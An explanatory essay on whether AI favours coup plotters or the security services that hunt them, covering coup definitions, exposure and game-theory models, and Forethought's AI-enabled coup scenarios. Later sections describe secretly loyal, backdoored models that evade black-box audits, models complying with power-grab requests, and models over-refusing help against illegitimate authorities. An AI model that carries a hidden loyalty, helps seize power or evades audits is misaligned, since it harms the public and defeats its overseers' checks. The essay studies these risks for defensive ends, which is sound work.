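# Does AI help coup plotters or the security services that look for them?

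## What a coup plot is and how one can be detected

A coup, or coup d'état, is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, usually military officers, to remove the chief executive. A coup plot is the preparation for one. Plotters need secrecy until they move, because a government that hears of them in time can arrest them. Governments therefore keep security services that look for plots, including secret police, domestic intelligence agencies, and military counterintelligence, which looks for spies and disloyalty inside the armed forces. Artificial intelligence may help either side. Security services can use it to sort far more messages, movements and payments than human analysts could, and plotters can use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting people, any of whom might reveal the plot. It is an open question which effect is larger, and under what kind of government.

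### The basic terms

On 26 June 2024, troops loyal to General Juan José Zúñiga, who had commanded Bolivia's army until the day before, occupied the main square of La Paz and tried to storm the presidential palace (Chin and Wright, 2024, *Can Bolivia Ever Escape the Coup Trap?*). The coup attempt collapsed within hours, and the authorities arrested Zúñiga, whose reasons remained in dispute.

To count coups, Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and visible move by soldiers or other members of the state elite against the chief executive. This excludes attempts by rebels, crowds and invading armies, though foreigners may play a supporting part, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991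 failed. When an attempt began in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added it to their running list the same day and left the outcome open for a week.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria by a lawful vote in 1962, dissolved parliament, and then sought powers beyond those the constitution allowed. Powell and Thyne leave him out of their list of coups because he was already the leader when he made the move. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He counts only rapid moves as self-coups and treats the slow, half-legal accumulation of power as a separate but overlapping category. Other scholars define the term differently, and Goldsmith notes that they disagree about where and when self-coups have happened.

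The incumbent is whoever holds office, lawfully or not. General Naguib took part in the Egyptian coup of 1952 and was the incumbent when Colonel Nasser moved against him in 1954.

Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to make coups harder to organise or less likely to succeed. Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* (1999) studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers relied on special loyalties, parallel armies and internal security agencies, and paid the armies and agencies well. The parallel armies are an example of counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin lists presidential guards, militarised police and militias as typical forms. She says the important feature of these forces is that they report to the regime separately from the military chain of command.

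### The life of a plot

A plot usually begins with someone sounding out colleagues to learn which of them are discontented, and anyone he asks could report him. On 11 November 1978, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero of Spain's Guardia Civil, a militarised police force, met fellow officers in the Cafetería Galaxia in Madrid to discuss staging a coup six days later, when the king would be abroad. Two of the officers, one from the police and one from the army, told their superiors. A court martial tried Tejero and another officer in 1980.

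At this stage there is little to find except a conversation, and an informer is the best source for it. Metadata (records of who communicated with whom, when and from where, but not what they said) would have helped less. If the men had carried mobile phones, location records would have placed several officers in the same café, as they would for any group of colleagues having coffee.

Each new recruit makes a plot easier to detect, because the plotters have to contact that person somehow and he or she may inform on them (formal models quantify this risk). How many members a plot needs depends on how coups work, and scholars disagree about that. Naunihal Singh argues in his book *Seizing Power* that coups depend on expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so they join whichever side they expect to win, and the plotters have to convince everyone that the outcome is already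 decided. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and seizures of power at the Forethought institute, sets out this account in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and argues that a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest cannot find out what their colleagues think.

The rival view treats a coup as a political contest for the support of the undecided. An essay in War on the Rocks quotes a historian who called the 20 July 1944 plot against Hitler a ballot among the generals, which the conspirators lost. If Singh is right, plotters can keep most of the army uninformed, which leaves a security service fewer people to overhear, but if a coup depends on winning support, a prudent plotter would sound out more people first. A draft CIA memorandum on El Salvador (1985) contains elements of both views, since the US embassy thought that any two of the main military commands could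 overthrow the government if the others stayed neutral.

A plotter's rank also matters. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 military coups and coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers outside the political elite led 286 of the 477, but attempts from the top of the hierarchy were much more likely to succeed. A chief of staff has routine reasons to phone brigade commanders and move units, whereas the same calls from a major would look odd. The plotters most likely to succeed may therefore also be the hardest to detect from their contacts.

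As plotters plan a coup, they set dates, list people to arrest, and sometimes move money. In South Vietnam in 1963, the CIA officer Lucien Conein met repeatedly with generals plotting against President Diem. According to Asia Times, he handed over roughly $68,000 to reward units that joined. Such payments leave a trace, and this one appears in a declassified CIA report. But it would not have given Diem's security services useful warning, because Conein paid it as the coup was starting. Conein himself had much less notice than he expected, although he had been talking to the plotters for months.

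Forces then begin to move. Columns of vehicles are hard to hide, but by this time a government has hours at most to respond. During the seizure itself, plotters need publicity instead of secrecy, so they take over radio stations to announce that they have won and occupy public buildings to make the announcement believable.

The traces are therefore faintest when there is most time to act on them. They also help only if somebody believes them. Before the uprising of December 1989 that nearly overthrew President Corazon Aquino of the Philippines, a Western diplomat heard that it would start in the first ten days of the month. It started just before midnight on the 1st. The diplomat later said, "I just blew it off," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attempted Coup Stirs Doubts on Intelligence* (1989).

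In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) examined unsuccessful terrorist attacks against the United States and concluded that police work and aggressive domestic intelligence collection had foiled most plots, especially domestic ones. Imaginative analysis of scattered clues had contributed much less. Terrorist plots are only loosely comparable to coup plots, because a coup plotter works inside the state and may outrank the officer investigating him.

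### Detection, deterrence and resistance

Detection means learning of a plot before the plotters act. It differs from deterrence, where people don't attempt a coup because they expect to fail or be punished, and from resistance, where soldiers and officials refuse to go along once a coup has begun.

Spain's experience shows the difference between detecting a plot, deterring plotters and resisting a coup. Informers exposed the café plot of 1978, but this and a court martial did not deter Tejero. On 23 February 1981 he stormed the Congress of Deputies with 200 armed Civil Guards, and a general in Valencia put tanks on the streets in support. The attempt failed because the king opposed it and nearly all the armed forces and police stayed with him. In October 1982 the authorities discovered another plan and arrested the planners more than three weeks before the chosen date. In 1985 the defence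 intelligence service, CESID, stopped a plot to kill the prime minister at a military parade, and the government chose not to prosecute anyone.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that rulers who counterbalance are less likely to lose power when a coup is attempted, chiefly because some soldiers then have reason to fight back. She did not find that counterbalancing reduced the number of attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of one in the following year. In a later interview, *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), she pointed to resentment within the regular military. A ruler's survival is therefore poor evidence that his services are good at finding plots, since a loyal guard regiment may have saved him after they found nothing.

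Forecasting which countries are at risk of a coup is different from detecting a plot. The CIA's *Military Coups* (1986) rated 81 countries on more than 30 indicators, including weak political institutions and policy disputes between the government and generals. It ranked Uganda as the most vulnerable, and Uganda's government fell that January. The agency took this as confirmation, although an insurgent army had overthrown the government, which is not a coup by the usual definition. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not identify any plotters. The CIA's El Salvador memorandum was explicitly not intended to pinpoint when a coup would happen.

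### The two arguments about AI

AI could help the security services watch more people with the same staff. Listening to telephone calls and reading reports takes people, so a service has had to choose whom to watch. Software that transcribes speech, summarises messages and compares them with travel and bank records could monitor an entire officer corps continuously and pass a handful of cases to human investigators. It might catch faint early signals that a small staff would miss. Officers who know they are being watched may also stop confiding in one another, which would deter plots. Davidson adds that AI systems could carry out a leader's instructions "with far fewer qualms" than human officials, whose ethical standards may make them balk at very harsh surveillance.

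Monitoring more people also creates more chances for error. A false positive is an innocent person whom the service flags as a plotter, and a false negative is a plotter whom it misses. The share of flagged officers who are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the watched population who are plotting. In almost any army, the base rate is almost always tiny, so even a system that rarely errs about any one officer can produce a list of mostly innocent people.

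AI may help plotters by reducing the number of people they need. Davidson argues that those who grab power have always depended on many others, which restrains them because they must offer justifications their helpers can accept, and some helpers will refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace staff, administrators and eventually soldiers, leaving fewer people who might hesitate or report the plan. He also thinks plotters would need the loyalty of only a small share of an automated force, say a tenth, if the other systems respond to a constitutional crisis by doing nothing.

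This argument is stronger for some plotters than for others. Davidson's clearest examples concern a head of state, who already directs officials and could order that military robots obey him. A discontented colonel has no such systems. AI might help him plan, but he would still need to win over unit commanders, and conversations of that kind undid the officers in Madrid. Much therefore depends on whether AI can replace the people most likely to inform, or only clerks and planners who would have known little anyway. If the plotter already controls the security services, the two arguments no longer conflict, because easier surveillance helps him too.

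### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can settle by experiment whether AI helps coup plotters or the security services. The experiment would have to give AI to some services and some plotters, withhold it from others, and count the plots that each service caught and missed. Plots are rare, and the missed ones can't all be counted. An undetected plot becomes visible if it leads to a coup attempt but leaves no record if its members abandon it, so no one knows what fraction of plots the services find.

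Detected plots are hardly easier to count than undetected ones. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours from their coup dataset, partly because the press often misses them and governments invent or exaggerate some to justify repression. They merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events. They rejected some of these, including 171 that they could not verify and 167 that involved no open challenge to the leader. Most of the 167 were plots and rumours. One came from Haiti, where the government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot. Nobody had acted yet, so Powell and Thyne could not tell whether anyone would have.

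The Cline Center (2022), a research group at the University of Illinois, includes thwarted conspiracies in its dataset of 975 events. It revises its classifications as information comes in. In 2024 the group changed a Brazilian case from an attempted coup to a conspiracy, and in February 2026 it withdrew a "conspiracy" label that it had assigned by mistake the week before. Archives eventually help, but Spain declassified files on its 1981 coup attempt only in February 2026. *Cantabria en los papeles desclasificados del 23F* (Allende, 2026) reports that the files include police monitoring of one region just after the attempt. Comparable files on plots from the age of AI may not be released for decades.

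That leaves indirect evidence, which runs roughly from the abstract to the particular:

- Formal models come first. They work out how the chance of exposure changes with the size of a group and the quality of monitoring, given assumptions about both.
- Scenario studies describe plots in which AI does the work of people. They can show that a route to power is conceivable, but give little idea of how likely it is.
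- Cross-national statistics compare coups in countries with and without secret police or political officers, the regime loyalists whom some rulers place in military units to report disloyalty.
- Case records show how services have watched their own armed forces, as in the alleged Nigerian plot of 2025.
- Technical tests measure how well software finds covert groups in data where the researchers know the answer. Court records from mass purges show what happens to people whom such methods flag wrongly.
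- Observed surveillance in autocracies, and AI companies' disclosures about their users, come closest to present practice. Neither was designed to measure how often plots come to light.
- Forensic cases deal with fabricated plots and faked recordings, and law determines how far a democracy may watch its soldiers and politicians in the first place.

Coups by people who control the security services come last, since there the watchers answer to the plotter.

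## Formal models of detection: fewer plotters against better monitoring

The risk of exposure grows with each person who joins a coup plot. Suppose each of n plotters has an independent chance h of exposing the plot, deliberately or not, before the coup begins. The plot then stays secret with probability (1 − h)^n, so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that there are twenty plotters and that h, the chance of exposure through any one of them, is 3%. The chance that the plot is exposed is then 46%. If AI could do the work of fifteen plotters, a possibility that scenario studies explore, the risk with the remaining five would fall to 14%. But better monitoring could raise h. If h rose to 10%, the risk with five plotters would be 41%, and at about 11.5% it would be back to 46%.

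When h is small, the chance of exposure depends mostly on n times h. If plots shrink to a quarter of their size, a service therefore has to make each plotter almost four times as likely to give the plot away to keep the same chance of exposure. Against a lone plotter, h would have to reach 46%, about fifteen times the original figure, and he has no accomplices to inform on him.

Using AI may also expose a plot, for instance if the company that runs the system notices what the plotters are asking for. If AI use exposes the plot with probability t, the total chance of exposure becomes 1 − (1 − h)^n(1 − t). With five plotters, an h of 10% and a t of 20%, it is 53%, which is higher than for the original plot of twenty.

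| Plotters (n) | Risk per plotter (h) | Risk from using AI (t) | Chance of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 3% | none | 46% |
| 5 | 3% | none | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | none | 41% |
| 5 | 11.5% | none | 46% |
| 1 | 46% | none | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 53% |

The better the monitoring, the lower the t needed to cancel the advantage of a smaller plot. Five plotters at an h of 10% lose their advantage over twenty at the old h of 3% once t reaches 8%. If monitoring had not improved, t would have to reach 37%.

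### Plotters differ, and their risks are linked

The formula assumes that each plotter's exposure is independent of the others'. In practice, plotters often serve in the same units and are watched by the same counterintelligence officer. Suppose h is 1% for the nine plots in ten that arise under lax monitoring and 21% for the one in ten that arises under close monitoring. The average is still 3%, but the chance of exposure falls from 46% to 26% for twenty plotters and from 14% to 11% for five. Shrinking the group now helps less, because even five plotters will probably be exposed under close monitoring and even twenty will probably escape detection under lax monitoring.

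Fear can also link the risks. A plotter who suspects that a colleague is about to inform has a reason to inform first, in the hope of leniency. If this suspicion is more common in larger groups, h grows with n and the formula understates the danger of recruiting.

Plotters also differ in how risky they are. If fifteen of the twenty are trusted aides with an h of 1% each, and the other five are unit commanders with an h of 8.8% each, the total risk is again 46%. Replacing the fifteen aides with AI lowers the risk only to 37%, because the commanders account for most of it. The risk falls from 46% to 14%, as in the formula, only if the people AI replaces are as likely to talk as those who remain.

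The count n should also include everyone the plotters approach, even those who refuse. The risk also grows with time. If each plotter's risk were 3% per month, five people who took four months to prepare would be as likely to be exposed as twenty who took one month.

### When both sides respond

A government chooses how much to spend on monitoring, and its opponents choose whether to act. Game theory studies such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

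In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) model an authoritarian government and an opposition group. The government decides how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, which means surveillance, censorship and other measures that stop opponents before they can organise. The opposition decides how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government stops the opposition early with probability S(r). If it fails to do so, the opposition brings it down with probability G(p), so the government falls with probability [1 − S(r)] × G(p). Effort takes resources, and digital technology reduces the resources each side needs for a given level of effort.

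A government represses more when it expects more organising, and the opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology therefore always increases both repression and the chance that the government stops its opponents early. This happens even if the technology helps only the opposition, because the government anticipates the extra organising.

Better technology can raise or lower the chance that the government falls. In a worked example, Dragu and Lupu set S(r) = r and G(p) = p, with costs of r²/(2a) and p²/(2a), where a is the level of technology. The government's best reply to the opposition is then r = ap, and the opposition's best reply to the government is p = a(1 − r). Together these give r = a²/(1 + a²) and p = a/(1 + a²), and the government falls with probability a/(1 + a²)². This probability is 22% when a is 0.25, peaks at 32% when a is about 0.58, and drops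 to 8% when a is 2. But a has no real-world units, so nobody can say which side of the peak a given country is on.

If technology helps only the government, its risk of downfall declines steadily. If technology helps only the opposition, the risk again rises and then falls, but the government is worse off throughout because it has to spend more on repression and faces a more determined opponent. The government also stops more opponents early in this case, so a rising number of foiled plots may mean that a ruler is in more trouble.

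More capacity to repress could also change what kind of regime a ruler wants. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019) finds that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while those with moderate capacity might allow open opposition. If AI moved a ruler from moderate to full capacity, this result suggests he might close down opposition he had previously tolerated.

These models fit coup plots imperfectly. Dragu and Lupu have mass movements in mind, such as Solidarity in communist Poland. In their model, the chance of early detection depends only on the government's effort, so the opposition can organise harder without becoming easier to find. Coup plotters usually can't, because each recruit makes the plot both stronger and more exposed. AI that did the work of recruits would weaken that trade-off, but the model can't show this effect because it leaves the trade-off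 out.

### The ruler's own agents

Rulers rely on security agencies to monitor people for them, but the agencies have different interests and rulers cannot fully check their work, a problem economists call moral hazard. Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, distinguish two ways agents can exploit their position. They can engage in politics, using their influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power, or in corruption, enriching themselves without affecting the ruler's share.

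In the model, the ruler and the agents both do better, and the ruler is more likely to survive, when politics is the agents' only temptation than when they can choose between politics and corruption. Dragu and Przeworski conclude that opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats.

This may limit how far technology can raise h. Software may flag a suspicious officer, but someone has to investigate him, and an investigator with a profitable sideline may not bother or may take the officer's money. AI might reduce the number of such investigators, but it would also make those who remained more powerful, and they could seize control of the government themselves, as some security services have done.

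### The guardianship dilemma

Armies pose a similar problem on a larger scale. The guardianship dilemma is that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. The usual conclusion is that a ruler facing a serious threat must build up his army and accept a higher risk of a coup.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues against earlier explanations of why rulers fail to manage this risk. Besley and Robinson argued that rulers who cannot credibly promise soldiers high enough pay will keep the army small. But no coups occur in their model, so it cannot explain real ones. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni argued that soldiers may overthrow a new democracy because it cannot promise to keep paying an army it no longer needs for repression. McMahon and Slantchev reply that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing danger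 of a coup should keep pay high.

The central feature of their own model is that a general who seizes power inherits the threat he was hired to fight, whether a foreign army or rebels at home. Let q be the chance that his coup succeeds and w the chance that his army defeats the threat. He values ruling at 1, his present position at b, and defeat at 0, and he loses c by staging a coup. A coup is worth qw − c to him and loyalty bw, so he stages one if w(q − b) is greater than c.

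For example, suppose a general has a q of 80%, a b of 0.4 and a c of 0.1. If the threat is weak and w is 80%, then w(q − b) is 0.32, which is more than c, so he rebels. If the threat is severe and w is only 17%, it is about 0.07, which is less than c, so he stays loyal, because power is not worth seizing if he will probably lose it to the enemy. This reverses the usual conclusion. McMahon and Slantchev cite two statistical studies that fit their view. Both found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in a crisis.

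A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always choose a mix of rewards and resources that keeps the general loyal, though this sometimes means a weaker army. A ruler who knows less about the threat than the general does can get this mix wrong. Underestimating the threat leaves the ruler with a loyal army that is too weak, while a ruler who overestimates it gives the general enough resources to make a coup attractive once the general sees that the danger is small. On this account, AI that improved a ruler's knowledge of foreign enemies or rebels could reduce the risk of a coup even if it did not monitor officers.

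Soldiers can also fail a ruler without staging a coup, by standing aside when a crowd or a rebel army tries to overthrow him. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, which gives it less reason to save the old one. Monitoring for coup plots might give little warning that soldiers will stand aside, since officers can decide to stay in barracks without conspiring first.

### Deterring officers or provoking them

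In McMahon and Slantchev's model, nobody can catch the general before he moves. Suppose we add a security service that uncovers his plot in time with probability d, leaving him with nothing. He then rebels only if w[(1 − d)q − b] is greater than c. With the illustrative numbers above and a weak threat, any d above about 34% keeps him loyal.

The exposure formula gives values for d. If h is 3%, a general who needs nineteen accomplices faces a 46% chance of exposure and stays loyal. If AI lets him manage with four, the risk falls to 14% and he goes ahead. If monitoring then raises h to 10%, the risk rises to 41% and he abandons the plan. Needing fewer accomplices would thus lead to more attempts as well as more successes, and better monitoring could prevent attempts that nobody hears about.

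Deterrence also depends on what happens to officers who do nothing wrong. If the service wrongly removes loyal generals with probability f, loyalty is worth only (1 − f)b. With d at 41%, the general in the example rebels after all once f exceeds about 13%. Intensive monitoring can therefore push loyal officers into plotting if it produces many false positives, and how many it would produce depends on base rates.

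A purge can also provoke a coup, because officers may strike before it weakens them. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models when dictators purge officers who might overthrow them. The ruler moves first and chooses the purge's severity, e. The officers see this choice and either strike at once, succeeding with probability p₁, or wait, which reduces their chance of success to p₂/(1 + e), where p₂ is their chance without a purge. They strike at once if p₁ is larger.

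The ruler can therefore purge safely only when the officers are weak but expect to recover. If p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 50%, the most severe purge they will tolerate has an e of 1.5, which cuts their future chance to the same 20%. If the figures are reversed, they strike even without a purge, because they expect to be weaker later. Sudduth concludes that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is low, not when it is high, as one might expect.

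Several rulers misjudged this. Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who kept the support of most of the army and overthrew him in 1971. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan was luckier. A few months after taking power in a 1969 coup, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and forces loyal to Nimeiry defeated it.

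Like a purge, a new surveillance system may hasten a plot if officers can see it coming, even though it discourages plots once it works. Suppose five plotters would have an even chance of winning if they kept their secret. At an h of 3%, their overall chance of success is 43%. If they expect the new system to raise h to 10%, which would cut that chance to 30%, they do better to strike before it is ready, unless they expect to grow much stronger in the meantime. A ruler who understands this would install the system when his officers are weak, for example soon after taking power.

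That would make the effect of surveillance harder to measure. If rulers expand surveillance when coups are already unlikely, countries with more of it will have fewer coups even if it has no effect. Sudduth tested her theory on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 and found strong support for it. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in the data. But she had to judge from news reports whether each dismissal was political. Baturo and Olar warn that research of this kind may fail to separate purges from ordinary reshuffles and may miss milder measures.

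Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging senior officers could also discourage unrest among the wider population, by showing that the regime can identify its opponents and remove even powerful ones. But the same purge might provoke colonels, who have the means to strike back.

### The missing values

No one knows the real values of h, n or t. Estimating h is difficult because abandoned plots leave no record and because deterrence prevents the plots that were most likely to fail. Research on protest illustrates the difficulty. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) analysed data from African provinces and US states, using rainfall to separate the effect of dissent on repression from the effect of repression on dissent. Where governments repressed preventively, the dissent that still occurred had no significant effect on how they responded. Likewise, the plots that still form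 under heavy surveillance are probably those whose members had unusual reasons to feel safe. If so, the share of these plots that a service catches understates the risk to an ordinary officer.

Counting plotters is about as hard, because a court's list of defendants may include innocent people and omit officers who heard the proposal, refused and kept quiet. The value of t depends on what AI companies record, what they notice and whom they tell, so it could change whenever a company changes its policy.

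Small errors in these values can reverse the answer. If five plotters replace twenty and the AI itself poses no risk, the plotters gain overall if monitoring has raised h from 3% to 8%, but the security service gains overall if h has risen to 13%. Historical records of coup plots are far too incomplete to distinguish 8% from 13%.

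## Scenario studies of plots in which AI replaces people

The exposure formula shows what a plot gains by shrinking, but not whether AI could shrink it. The fullest argument that it could is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Nobody has yet staged a coup of the kind they describe, so they reason from assumptions about future AI and illustrate the results with short fictional cases. Their argument has four steps:

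1. Seizing and holding power takes many people.
2. These people can refuse to help, or tell someone.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work. The authors mean AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.
4. A small group, or even one person, could therefore stage a coup with few human helpers or none, and could prepare it in greater secrecy.

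The authors wrote in April 2025 that this would take AI far beyond anything then available, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

They expect AI to create three risk factors, and they worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Leaders of institutions could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey them alone. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and armies or governments could then deploy those systems without knowing about it. A few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI, because few companies can afford to develop it and those in charge may keep the best models to themselves.

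One of their fictional cases combines all three. In 2030 the US government centralises AI development under Dr Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later generation of AI. Outside organisations test the new systems rigorously but do not detect the loyalty, and the armed forces deploy drones and tanks that run on the AI. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House.

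The testers' failure to find anything is the crucial event in this story for the contest between plotters and security services, but it is an assumption. A scenario can show that a series of steps is coherent and which safeguards would have to fail, but not that they would fail, because the writer decides what the auditors notice. It also doesn't provide a probability. If the Reeves story needs five developments, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 3% chance. Other routes to the same outcome would raise its total probability, and Forethought describes several, including hacking military robots and secretly manufacturing a private drone force.

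### Whether force still needs soldiers

Companies that build fighter aircraft have enough weapons to threaten a government, but Davidson knew of none that had staged a coup. In the AXRP interview, he said that the companies need soldiers to use the weapons, and that those soldiers are strongly committed to the rule of law. He also said that several competing suppliers would have to conspire. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for soldiers, and thinks one, two or three companies might end up supplying the most powerful AI.

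This reply does not answer the objection for any army that still consists of people. Forethought adds that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But those other forces must stay passive, and in Naunihal Singh's account of coups, they do so when they believe the plotters have already won.

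Another of Forethought's fictional cases concerns this belief. Most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers use advanced hacking tools to make the system tell everyone at once that their coup has the military's support. Human soldiers still seize the buildings, but the plotters don't have to sound out dozens of commanders beforehand. The plan depends on officers trusting the system more than what a colleague in another unit would tell them by telephone.

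Davidson thought it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to powerful AI would be enough for a plotter who had no AI-run forces. He expected such a plotter to use the AI mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the army and government. He said the alternative, building weapons quickly in automated factories, depends on the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence. Such factories would employ few potential informers, but they would still need land, electricity and deliveries, all of which outsiders can notice.

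### Whether AI systems would refuse or inform

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, their training determines whether they refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups. It also wants systems in high-stakes settings such as the military to alert independent people when someone asks for such help, a practice it calls "AI whistleblowing".

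Current models do not reliably refuse to help users take power from others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with 576 requests for help with shifting power, each of which stated a goal but no method. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6% of requests to take power from another party. For these power grabs, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, so refusals might hinder a plotter who delegates work to AI agents.

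However, a plotter can choose the most compliant model, and the models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. The test also provides little evidence about coups in particular, because many requests concerned ordinary rivalries, such as those at work, and the models refused 20.3% of control requests that did not involve shifting power. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and models that reason first may answer differently.

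Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026) tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of historical authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the hardest versions, where the request did not state its purpose, all five complied almost every time.

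According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic then used the test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which scored better. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, gives later results for one of the harder versions: Claude Fable 5 refused 22 of 24 requests, GLM 5.2 refused one of 21, and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none. Training on a test can raise scores without making a model equally careful elsewhere, and Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen. Even if Claude has become more careful in general, a plotter could use DeepSeek instead.

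A model's refusal also differs from a person's. An officer who declines to join a plot still knows about it and may report it. If a model refuses to help, the plotter can ask another, and the refusal endangers him only if the model or the company reports his request. Neither PowerBench nor Hall's test measured whether that happens.

Refusals may also protect rulers who have no right to office, since a model that refuses to help a colonel overthrow a dictator may also refuse to help citizens criticise him. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. They put 1,290 queries to 18 models, according to their summary of the same title from Philosophy of Computing. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial models, which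 refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments and leaders in restrictive countries but only 14% in permissive ones.

### New witnesses and records

Plotters who replace people with AI may create new ways to be caught. Forethought said in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took so much technical work. A plotter who tried it then would have had to recruit engineers, any of whom could have revealed the plot.

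Automated AI research could remove the need for engineers in a plot to build a secretly loyal AI, but somebody would still have to tell the research system what to do. The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) treats this instruction as the plot's weak point. The instruction has to be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, so a company that reviews what people ask its research systems to do could find it. If the company traces a secret loyalty to an employee, it can dismiss him, and prosecutors can charge him. Prosecution is a weaker threat to agents of a foreign state.

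Forethought answers that senior executives may be able to escape such review by demanding unmonitored access to the best models, on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. The study therefore proposes that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that access to models without safeguards require more than one person's permission. Companies would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering could be detected.

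Most of these measures deliberately involve people in work that AI would otherwise do without them. A chief executive who wanted to remove the measures would have to give orders that employees could question or report. This protection weakens as the number of employees falls, so it matters whether companies adopt the measures before or after they automate their research. AI companies' records on outside customers raise separate privacy and legal questions.

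### Whether an audit would find a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an openly available language model to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet them, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

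The researchers then ran black-box audits, in which auditors can question a model but cannot inspect its internal workings or training data. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing with any of the five techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the name, the techniques exposed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the technique and model.

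These percentages are shares of individual answers, so an auditor who kept asking would do better than they suggest. When questioned directly with the right name, each of the three models gave at least three revealing answers out of thirty, while the original, untrained models gave none. But Lamerton and Roger also trained versions on harmful examples diluted with ordinary data, and those gave at most one revealing answer in thirty under the same questioning.

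Guessing the name may be feasible. The LessWrong essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 if every insider with the necessary access is included. An auditor who also has to guess the conditions would need many more conversations. Testing 25 names under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 names would take four million.

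Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random samples from each dataset. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples it rated most worrying were harmful. When one in 32 samples was harmful, one of the three it rated most worrying was harmful. These numbers are small, but one suspicious sample could be enough to start an investigation. An outside auditor can inspect the data only if the company hands it over, and according to the paper, more sophisticated attackers may be able to disguise harmful data.

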